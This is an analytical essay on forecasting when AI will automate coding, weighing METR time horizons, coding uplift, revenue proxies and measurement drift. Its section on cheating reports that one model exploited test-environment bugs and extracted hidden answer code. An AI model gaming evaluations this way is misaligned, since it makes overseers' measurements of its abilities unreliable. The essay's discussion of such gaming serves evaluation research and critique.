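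Jurkovic pointed out that the people METR timed had a horizon of only about 90 minutes when scored the same way as the AIs, because they often failed at longer tasks. If human engineers can run an AI company with a 90-minute horizon, a requirement of 10 years looks excessive. He still set his own threshold at six weeks. If the horizon's doubling time stays constant, the difference between the co-authors' thresholds shifts the forecast by about 28 months.

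Both arguments are sensible, and it is hard to think of a measurement in 2025 that would have decided between them. Better human baselines would have helped with Lifland's factor of 20, but they wouldn't have shown whether six months of real work was the right starting point.

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland put about 90% on growth in time horizons speeding up, compared with 45% in the original model. He argued that an AI better than the best humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which doubling at a constant rate can't produce. He also thought that going from 100-year to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute to five-minute tasks, since an AI that can manage a century of work must already be very good at planning and noticing its mistakes.

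The argument from infinity is fairly convincing about the end of the curve, if one accepts that such an AI will exist. It is much less informative about the next few years, because growth could stay steady until AI is close to matching people at everything and only then accelerate. Lifland expects AIs' success rates to start falling less steeply with task length as the acceleration approaches, but he said in the interview that this didn't seem to be happening yet. He named the shape of the curve and the disagreement about the threshold as the method's two biggest limitations.

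### A threshold revised after a new model

Forecasters sometimes change their thresholds. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That threefold cut removes 1.6 doublings, so at his new estimate of four months per doubling, it alone brings the AC forward by about six months. His median moved further, from late 2029 to mid-2028, because he also shortened the doubling time and included several new models.

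Opus 4.6 therefore affected his forecast twice. Its long measured horizon supported a faster growth law, and its performance in use persuaded him to lower the threshold. This isn't necessarily double counting. If a model with a 12-hour horizon is more useful than he expected at that horizon, an AC may need a shorter horizon than he thought.

But someone who already finds a model impressive because of its test results may count the same evidence twice without noticing. To guard against this, a forecaster could write down, before anyone has built a model with a 24-hour horizon, what such a model should be able to do at work. The forecaster should then lower the threshold if the model does better than predicted and raise it if the model does worse.

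### RE-Bench and the gaps after it

Lifland trusted the second 2025 method more because it lists the gaps between a benchmark and the real job instead of allowing for them all with one very long time horizon. The first step is to forecast when AI will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, which the forecasters treated as saturation. They thought the best human would score about that much with eight hours per task, and it beats roughly 95% of the human attempts. The second step is to estimate how many months each of the seven gaps will take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. The simulation then adds up the months and shortens the total to allow for AI speeding up research.

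These are the median estimates, in months:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
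| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

If AI reaches 1.5 at the end of 2026 and progress stays at its 2024 pace, adding each forecaster's summed medians to that date gives an SC in September 2029 for Jurkovic, July 2030 for Lifland and March 2033 for FutureSearch. These dates come from adding medians, which the simulation does not do. Each estimate has a long upper tail, so the median of the total is usually somewhat larger than the sum of the medians.

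The method's main benefit is that it helps people see where they disagree. Schwarz, writing for FutureSearch, says the biggest disagreement is about feedback. AI companies train their systems on work that a person or a program can grade. He argues that if a project takes people six months and has no automatic test, producing or checking training examples may also take about six months. The forecasters also disagreed about cost. His team expected the price of running a model of a given ability to fall about tenfold a year, while Lifland and Jurkovic relied on an estimate of fiftyfold.

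Some of the gap estimates rest on very little evidence. For the feedback gap, Lifland guessed how many months of progress AI would need to handle RE-Bench tasks without automatic scoring. He multiplied that by 2 to 10 because real tasks are harder to judge, then took 10% to 50% of the result because AI would already have learned part of this. He had an AI model, o3-mini, combine the ranges, and it returned 0.8 to 45 months. His median was six months, but the upper end of that interval is more than 50 times the lower end.

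Even with the threshold split into seven gaps, someone still has to decide whether an AI that has crossed them would be a superhuman coder (SC). Lifland and Jurkovic note that the benchmarks needed to check when AI crosses each gap don't exist yet, though somebody may build them.

### Coding uplift

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred to forecast the AC from coding uplift. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the part due to AI is the uplift minus 1. In the simple version of the method in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, this quantity doubles at a constant rate:

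months = D × log₂((U_AC − 1) ÷ (U_now − 1)).

D is the doubling time, U_now is today's uplift, and U_AC is the uplift when an AC arrives. Kokotajlo's medians were 5 months for D, 2x for U_now and 20x for U_AC. The part of the uplift due to AI has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

| Uplift now | Uplift at AC | Months | Date |
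|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.04x | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |
| 4x | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04x comes from a METR study that found uplifts of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thinks are too low. The 4x is the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. The project's full model produces an AC at an uplift of 32x. Kokotajlo chose a number below 32x because the full model doesn't account for AI doing some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

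Kokotajlo's doubling time was also partly a judgement. The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Adjusting for the newer model being unusually good for its date gives 3.5 months. He chose 5 months, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, both thought growth was slower. A doubling time of 3.5 months would shorten the wait from 21 months to 15.

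This method's advantage over time horizons is that more of the uncertainty is about something measurable, though the forecast is not much more certain overall. In the table, raising the threshold from 20x to 32x delays the AC by less than four months, whereas uncertainty about today's uplift spreads the forecast over 31 months. Companies could reduce that uncertainty now by giving AI to only some of their engineers and comparing the two groups' speed.

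It is less clear that any particular uplift means an AC has arrived. A reader commented under the post that a large speed-up doesn't show that AI can work without the engineers. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding instantly and people do the remaining 5% at their old speed. The work then takes a twentieth of the time, an uplift of 20x. But if the company fired its engineers, it couldn't finish anything, so it would rather give up the AI. If people did only 3% of the work, the uplift would be 33x, and there would still be no AC.

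The full model avoids this by assuming that the share of coding AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that doesn't level off before 100%. The AI Futures Project thinks it unrealistic that people would always stay better at some coding tasks. This view is plausible in the long run, but the threshold problem remains, because data from the early part of the curve can't show whether AI will get stuck at 97% for a few years.

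Coding is also only part of research. METR (2026) connects the two with the Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics. Research output is Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1−β), where q_n is the amount of code, q_o is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spend on coding. If AI multiplies the amount of code by u and leaves the other work unchanged, output rises by a factor of u^β. For a researcher who spends half her time coding, a 20x coding uplift multiplies output by only about 4.5. Greenblatt privately estimated that AI made research work as a whole 1.7 times as productive, and this estimate was one of the sources for Kokotajlo's 2x. Under METR's formula, it would imply a coding uplift of 2x if coding took about three-quarters of the time, or 2.9x if it took half.

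### The leading company's revenue

The project's other new proxy is the annualised revenue of the leading AI company. The forecasters relate revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI, which was rising by about 15 points a year in August 2026. They then guess what the leading company's revenue will be when it first has an AC.

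If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach a threshold of ten times today's revenue in 12 months and a threshold of a hundred times in 24. The forecasters expect growth to slow, so they assume that revenue will grow fivefold to sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, it would reach the same thresholds in about 15 and 31 months.

Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, and customers who pay for an AI presumably find it useful. But revenue is only loosely connected to an AC. As the forecasters acknowledge, revenue also depends on a company's profit margins and how much computing power it devotes to serving customers. A company with an AC might even earn less if it took computing power away from customers to run the AC on its own research. The definition of an AC doesn't imply any particular amount of revenue, so the revenue threshold is even more of a guess than the uplift threshold.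 The project gives uplift the most weight of its three current methods.

### A physicist's critique of the 2025 model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym published a critique of Lifland and Jurkovic's model after going through its code. He objected most to the growth law in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. All the doublings together can never take more than 45 months, so AI's starting time horizon hardly affects the forecast date. If AI started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would reach a 10-year horizon only about eight months later. He saw this as a sign that the forecasters had picked a curve that gives an early date almost regardless of the data.

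He also fitted two curves to METR's 11 measurements. Both bend upwards and fit about equally well, but by 2030 one reaches an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Choosing between them therefore requires some other argument, and he thought the forecasters' arguments were weak.

Some of his complaints were about differences between the write-up and the code. The authors had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation didn't use it. It used their own guesses for the saturation date, which the fit had only "informed". The fit also assumed that scores would level off at around 2. If the authors had assumed a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never have reached 1.5. He also ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI research in 2022 had gone at only 0.6 times the speed it would have had with no AI help, which makes no sense.

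Lifland and Kokotajlo paid him $500 for finding mistakes, and replied at length in late 2025. The impossible speed in 2022 came from the bug they later described in their note on the forecast. They answered the 15-nanosecond example by saying that an AI with a much shorter horizon should also start with a much longer doubling time, because if doublings get easier as AI gets more capable, a less capable AI is further back on the same curve. This is a good answer to the example, but it doesn't show that the curve is the right one. They agreed that many curves fit the data, and said they should have given accelerating growth more weight, mainly because of the arguments about infinite horizons and planning skills.

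The corrections, together with changes that another critic, Peter Johnson, had suggested, moved Lifland's median on the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors described revisions of this size as normal in a young field. They may be right, but a reader who had planned around the original 55% would have seen it fall by almost half without any news about AI.

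The two sides disagreed most about whether such a model is worth having. The physicist thought people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with neither a strong theory nor a record of matching the data. The authors replied that the alternative is intuition alone. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, assumes something about AI whether or not she writes down a number. That is a fair defence of making a model, but it doesn't make the output more reliable than the guesses that went into it.

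The scenario's 2027 date predates the published timelines model and didn't come from it. Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing the scenario, and that the model came late in the project, when changing the scenario's dates would have been a lot of work. He described the model as mainly an explanation of their reasoning.

### Why nobody can validate the proxy

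Medicine has a well-developed way of testing proxies. A trial that waits for patients to die or recover may take many years, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for when this is safe. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome, and the two must be related. The hardest criterion to meet is that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that once researchers know a patient's blood pressure, they can't predict her risk of a stroke any better by also knowing whether she took the drug.

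A surrogate can seem obviously sound and still fail. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs that suppress the irregular beats. In a large trial later, the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients taking them died at more than twice the rate of those taking a placebo.

Researchers could discover this because they knew both the heartbeat and the outcome for many patients. Many AI systems have a measured time horizon, but none has reached the SC milestone, so forecasters can't check whether the proxy and the outcome are related, let alone whether the proxy captures everything. The first SC will provide only one case, and it will come too late to help forecast the milestone.

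If time horizon met Prentice's strictest criterion, it would capture everything relevant, and two models with the same horizon would be equally close to an SC, regardless of who trained them or how. There are reasons to doubt this. A company can train its models on tasks that resemble METR's, which may lengthen the measured horizon more than it improves the models' everyday work. Naam also finds a growing gap between extrapolations of METR's chart and OpenAI's real tasks.

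Forecasters can test the proxies on nearer events. They could use a model's time horizon to predict how much it will speed up a team of engineers, then measure the speed-up. Repeated success would show that the proxy works for systems like today's, but the relationship might not hold for a system that needs no engineers, just as a surrogate endpoint that works for one class of drugs can fail for another.

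Forecasters can also look for a threshold that already exists. Before a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, they could compare computers' chess ratings with the champion's, because both were rated on the same scale. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) suggests using the human brain in a similar way. He thinks extrapolation works better for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, and that for tasks it can't do at all, forecasters should ask what resources the brain needs. He estimates that AI companies already have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data, so the missing piece is an algorithm as good as the brain's.

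Evolution found the brain's algorithm using at most 10⁴⁵ arithmetic operations. If AI developers have used up to 10³⁰ so far, their search for a comparable algorithm could end anywhere in the remaining 15 factors of ten. Erdil expects their total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the 15 and gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. The brain is at least a real example of a system that can do the work. But the 20% assumes that the search is equally likely to end in each factor of ten, and no experiment supports that assumption or the choice of a 10-year time horizon.

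### When three proxies agree

In August 2026, forecasts based on time horizon, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the AC. The AI Futures Project found this somewhat encouraging, and it made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. He said he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce. If so, the methods could have disagreed by ten years, so their agreement is some evidence for the dates.

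Agreement among the three methods would be stronger evidence if they were independent. Each estimates the same quantity in the same model, the "effective compute" an AC needs, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The model then converts each estimate into a date using the same assumptions about how fast effective compute will grow. If those assumptions overstate the growth, all three dates will be too early.

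Suppose each method's date has a typical error (standard deviation) of two years. If the errors were independent, averaging three methods would reduce it to about 1.2 years. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, averaging would reduce it only to about 1.9 years, so the second and third methods would barely improve the forecast. Nobody knows the real correlation, but with one model and the same few people choosing the inputs, it is probably high.

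The same people also chose the thresholds, after years of thinking about when AI would automate coding. Someone who expects an AC in about 2028 may find a one-year time horizon, a 20x uplift and a certain level of revenue all reasonable because they fit that expectation. In a footnote to the August post, they concede that they could have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs. If Kokotajlo had kept his three-year threshold instead of revising it in April, the time-horizon date would have been about six months later and the agreement less close.

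So the agreement mostly shows that each forecaster's guesses are consistent with one another. A better test would be to give each proxy to a different group. Each group would choose a threshold without seeing the other groups' work and make its own assumptions about growth. If their dates still agreed, shared expectations would be a less likely explanation.

The forecasts changed again within three months. In August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. In November Lifland and colleagues forecast 2027, which moved his median about a year or more earlier, in response to METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up. METR had said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the estimate measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, so the new evidence was another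 proxy. If one rough estimate could move the date that far, the agreement in August had not established it very precisely, though the forecasters may well have been right to change their minds.

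## Checking whether a proxy still measures the same thing

When a proxy rises, either AI has improved or the measurement has changed. Since METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, it has replaced some of the tasks, switched testing software and corrected the way it fits its curves. At least one newer model has also cheated on the tasks more than any public model before it. Any of these can move a forecast date even if AI is no closer to the milestone.

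Proxy drift of this sort takes at least five forms:

| What changes | Warning sign | Measured case |
|---|---|---|
| The test itself | Old systems get new scores | New tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55% |
| The room left at the top | Error margins widen and few tasks defeat the best systems | Only 5 of 228 tasks take people 16 hours |
| How systems get their scores | Scores drop on private tasks, or depend on how judges treat cheating | One model's horizon was 11, 71 or over 270 hours |
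| The people or tasks in the sample | People drop out or hold tasks back | 30% to 50% of developers in a trial held tasks back |
| The link to real work | Everyday success rises more slowly than test scores | An 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on OpenAI's own work |

Some of this drift is due to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the regressional kind, choosing whatever scores highest also selects for lucky errors, so the model at the top of a noisy chart is probably a little worse than it looks. In the extremal kind, a relationship that held for ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. In the causal kind, someone raises the measure directly without improving the underlying ability, for example by training an AI on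 the test questions. In the adversarial kind, someone with other aims exploits the measure. Drift can also occur without any of these, as when a horizon changes because METR rewrote some tasks.

### New tasks and a corrected curve

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. It added 73, dropped 15 and changed the description or the human time of 53 others. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest. It then tested some of the old models again:

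| Model | Horizon on old tasks | Horizon on new tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The models were the same as before, but the estimates for the older ones fell and those for the newer ones rose. This made the trend since 2023 steeper, shortening its doubling time from 165 days to 131. For a forecaster who needs 16 more doublings, that brings the date forward by about 18 months. Part of the difference may come from METR having tested fewer models on the new tasks. METR also thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it accepted a slight change in what it was estimating to get a better test. This seems reasonable, but a forecaster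 who moves a date by 18 months because of it is responding to a change in the test rather than to any new AI.

The correction in March concerned the curve. For each AI, METR estimates the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) explains that the old calculation included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong AI succeeds at most of the tasks, so its curve comes down to 50% only near the end of the range, and a flatter curve gets there later. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed the earlier ones less.

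Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very short, easy tasks. In the same analysis, METR altered the data so that every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success, and the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its results had improved. The failures on short tasks had flattened the curve of success rate against task length. Without them, the curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A difference of a few hours between two leading models' horizons can therefore come from tasks that take a person five minutes.

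### Running out of hard tasks

To locate an AI's limit, METR needs tasks that the AI can do and tasks that it can't. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few that could put an upper bound on its ability. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time, according to Cotra. METR released the enlarged task set in late January, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the set as nearly saturated.

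In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours. None takes more than 30 hours. Since then METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

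The longest tasks have the least certain lengths. METR found that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. With errors that large, many tasks rank among the longest because someone overestimated their lengths, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

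The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks people have exaggerated the problem. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he observes that Mythos exhausted the tasks only at 50% reliability, and that they leave plenty of room at 80% or 95%. He is right that the 80% horizons are much shorter. But METR's 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% one, and in a note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026), one of its main authors warns that the two horizons are not fully independent. With other reasonable curves, recent models' 80% horizons are up to twice as long. Moving to 80% would keep the test usable for a while, provided METR fitted that part of the curve properly.

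Wide intervals matter less when comparing models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, even though the second is obviously better. But every model attempts the same tasks, so if those tasks happen to be too easy, every model's horizon is overestimated. As METR notes, this makes comparisons somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, though still not precise enough to tell whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead.

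Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but they might not measure the same ability. Several people can usually split up a month of software work, but they can't usefully split up an hour of debugging. Cotra therefore wonders whether an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size by dividing them among copies of itself. She thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months. If it works even partly, going from a two-week horizon to a one-year horizon could require much less improvement than the number of doublings suggests. This would be extremal drift, and forecasts that assume a constant doubling time would place milestones too late.

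METR has also tried a measure with no fixed list of tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. The trial used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and it found expenditure horizons of $0 to $3,300 for six AI models. The contest has no maximum score, but each record makes the next improvement harder. METR started all six models from the 78th record, and future models would have to start there too, without having seen the later records.

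### Cheating and training for the test

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task had ruled out. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the horizon depended on what to do about it:

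| Cheating attempts count as | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

At four months per doubling, the difference between the top and bottom rows is about 18 months of progress. None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting an attempt as a failure assumes the AI couldn't have done the task honestly, when it may have just found a quicker way to score. Counting it as a success gives credit for breaking the test. Leaving it out removes all the data on several of the long tasks, which is why the middle row's interval extends to 11,400 hours, almost six years of work.

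METR considers none of these figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge whether a model is dangerous, but a forecaster can't use the conclusion as evidence that the trend has continued, because METR assumed that it had.

A model can also get better at a test without breaking any rules. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and most models have similar horizons with or without them, but Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, when METR left them out. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, where the model succeeded 86% to 100% of the time on four problems that its predecessor had solved at most half the time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR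 suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at this kind of problem, and that a handful of tasks can have a large effect on a horizon. That may well be right, but the scores would look the same if some of the solutions had leaked into the training data.

A company can raise its models' scores on a test without training on the answers. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models in 2025 were in the one-to-four-hour range, where METR had only 14 tasks, all with public topics, so a company could train its models on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. METR acknowledges that companies can also train on any task that a program can grade, so an automatically graded test will tend to overstate their models' abilities unless its tasks are more realistic than the ones the companies train on.

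In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems from the previous year's forecasts. OpenAI's models had often failed these 138 problems, but at least 59.4% of them (82 problems) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the full set, so an AI that answered every problem correctly might score only about 84%, unless some of its answers happened to match what the faulty tests required. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so faulty tests may have caused many of the failures in the remaining 19%. Training on the problems, by contrast, raises scores. Near 84%, any further gain is at least as likely to come from memory as from skill, and it is impossible to tell which from the score.

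OpenAI stopped treating SWE-bench Verified as a measure of frontier progress and recommended the harder SWE-bench Pro instead. SWE-bench Pro also needs tests that accept every correct solution, and its problems also become less useful once models have trained on them. Anyone who switches to it should audit a sample of its problems before relying on it, and again once scores stop rising.

### Developers who won't work without AI

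Coding uplift avoids some of these difficulties because it measures people doing their own work. The best way to estimate it is a randomised trial, in which chance decides whether a developer may use AI on each task. METR ran its first trial from February to June 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

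METR (2026) reports on a larger trial that began in August 2025. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new developers (from 15% less to 9% more). These results correspond to uplifts of 1.22x and 1.04x, the range on which Kokotajlo's lower bound is based.

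METR doesn't trust the new figures much, because the developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to join the study. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR they were holding back some tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged developers further. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and had trouble saying how long each task took.

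People held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most, so the results are probably too low, by an unknown amount.

This kind of bias can hide progress completely. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take her ten hours without AI. AI cuts some to eight hours and others to one, and she refuses to enter the one-hour tasks in the trial.

| | Tasks that take 8 hours with AI | Tasks that take 1 hour with AI | True uplift | Uplift in the trial |
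|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 8 | 2 | 1.5x | 1.25x |
| Next year | 4 | 6 | 2.6x | 1.25x |
| Later | 0 | 10 | 10x | No tasks to measure |

Her true uplift rises from 1.5x to 2.6x while the trial finds 1.25x both times. Then the trial runs out of tasks.

The comparison group should also disappear faster as the automated coder (AC) gets closer. If AI makes a developer u times as fast, a task that takes her an hour with AI takes u hours without it, so doing it unaided takes u − 1 extra hours. That is one extra hour at an uplift of 2x, and 19 at 20x, Kokotajlo's estimate for an AC. In his forecast, the extra time doubles every five months. METR could pay developers for this time, but at 20x and $150 an hour, it would have to pay $2,850 for each task that takes an hour with AI.

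Payment doesn't solve every problem, either. Developers who have used AI for years may be slower without it than they used to be, and the few who still work without it will be less and less typical. A trial in 2028 might then find a large uplift from AI partly because developers had become worse at working without it.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials where everyone gets the same tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would stop developers from choosing between tasks but make them more likely to refuse to take part. An AI company can tell some of its engineers to work without AI for a month, but it would lose much of their output, and that loss would grow each year.

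### Surveys of Anthropic's staff

Surveys need no comparison group, so they can continue after trials have become impractical. The two surveys of Anthropic's staff that the AI Futures Project used to estimate the growth of uplift differed in more than the model:

| Model | Who answered | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Staff chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | Median | 1.25x |
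| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Anthropic staff | Geometric mean | 4x |

Changing the statistic could look like a large improvement in AI. If five people answer 1.2x, 1.2x, 1.25x, 3x and 10x, the median is 1.25x and the geometric mean is 2.2x. The choice of people, however, may have made the rise look smaller. If heavy users gain more than their colleagues, as they presumably do, a broader sample in September would have given an even lower figure and so a larger rise.

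People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. After METR's first trial, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, an uplift of 1.25x. In fact, it had slowed them to about 0.84x their normal speed. The Anthropic staff also estimated 1.25x. They used a better model and may have judged its effect more accurately, but the METR developers gave the same figure when AI had slowed them down.

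The AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that the growth is still informative unless the bias has been increasing. However, even a constant bias can distort a forecast that extrapolates uplift minus 1. If the staff overstated their speed by 25% in both surveys, the reported 1.25x and 4x would really be 1x and 3.2x. Uplift minus 1 would then have started at zero, so it would have no doubling time. The surveys do suggest that uplift rose, since only a very large error could account for the whole change, but they are much weaker evidence about how many months uplift minus 1 takes to double.

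According to The Indian Express, the 12x that Anthropic's staff later reported to METR was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The 12x figure is for productivity across all of their work, so it doesn't belong on the same line as the coding surveys.

Estimates from outside Anthropic are lower. *Investigación*, the Spanish version of METR's list of research, includes a May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates of the change in the value of their work were between 1.4x and 2x. METR thought even these figures might be too high. The same list distinguishes uplift in value from uplift on old tasks and on new ones. An engineer who uses AI to write ten small programs she would never have bothered to write herself could honestly report a large speed-up on them, even though her work is worth only slightly more. As AI gets cheaper to use, more of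 people's tasks will probably be like these.

### Test scores and everyday work

The largest remaining question is whether a high score still means the same thing for ordinary work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are so artificial that the chart shows almost nothing about how AI will affect work. METR's original study rated its tasks for messiness, meaning how much they shared the difficulties of real work. No model at the time succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

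A low success rate on messy tasks doesn't by itself invalidate a forecast. If success on messy tasks rises at the same rate as on clean ones, a forecaster can allow for the difference by choosing a higher threshold, as Lifland did when he multiplied his by 20. The forecast becomes unreliable if the gap between the two success rates is widening.

In November 2026, METR extended its tests with new tasks, including much longer ones and some that require judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks where no program could grade the answer. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff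 found none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that the models do better on checkable work than on work that requires judgement, but one round of testing can't show whether the gap is growing.

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with horizons on real work, using figures that OpenAI and Google had released about AI agents doing their researchers' own tasks. At 80% reliability, he finds a horizon on those tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long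 for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

OpenAI's success rates, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, allow a rough check. The last two rows below come from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the first two rows, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

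| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon in October agrees with Naam's and had hardly grown since March. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in those seven months, doubling about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months. OpenAI's agents had become much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they extrapolate the curve to tasks much shorter than the two-hour tasks in the data.

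Naam is right about the size of the gap at 80% reliability, but his claim that it is widening fast depends on choosing that level. Google's figures cover only one period, so they can't show whether the gap is widening.

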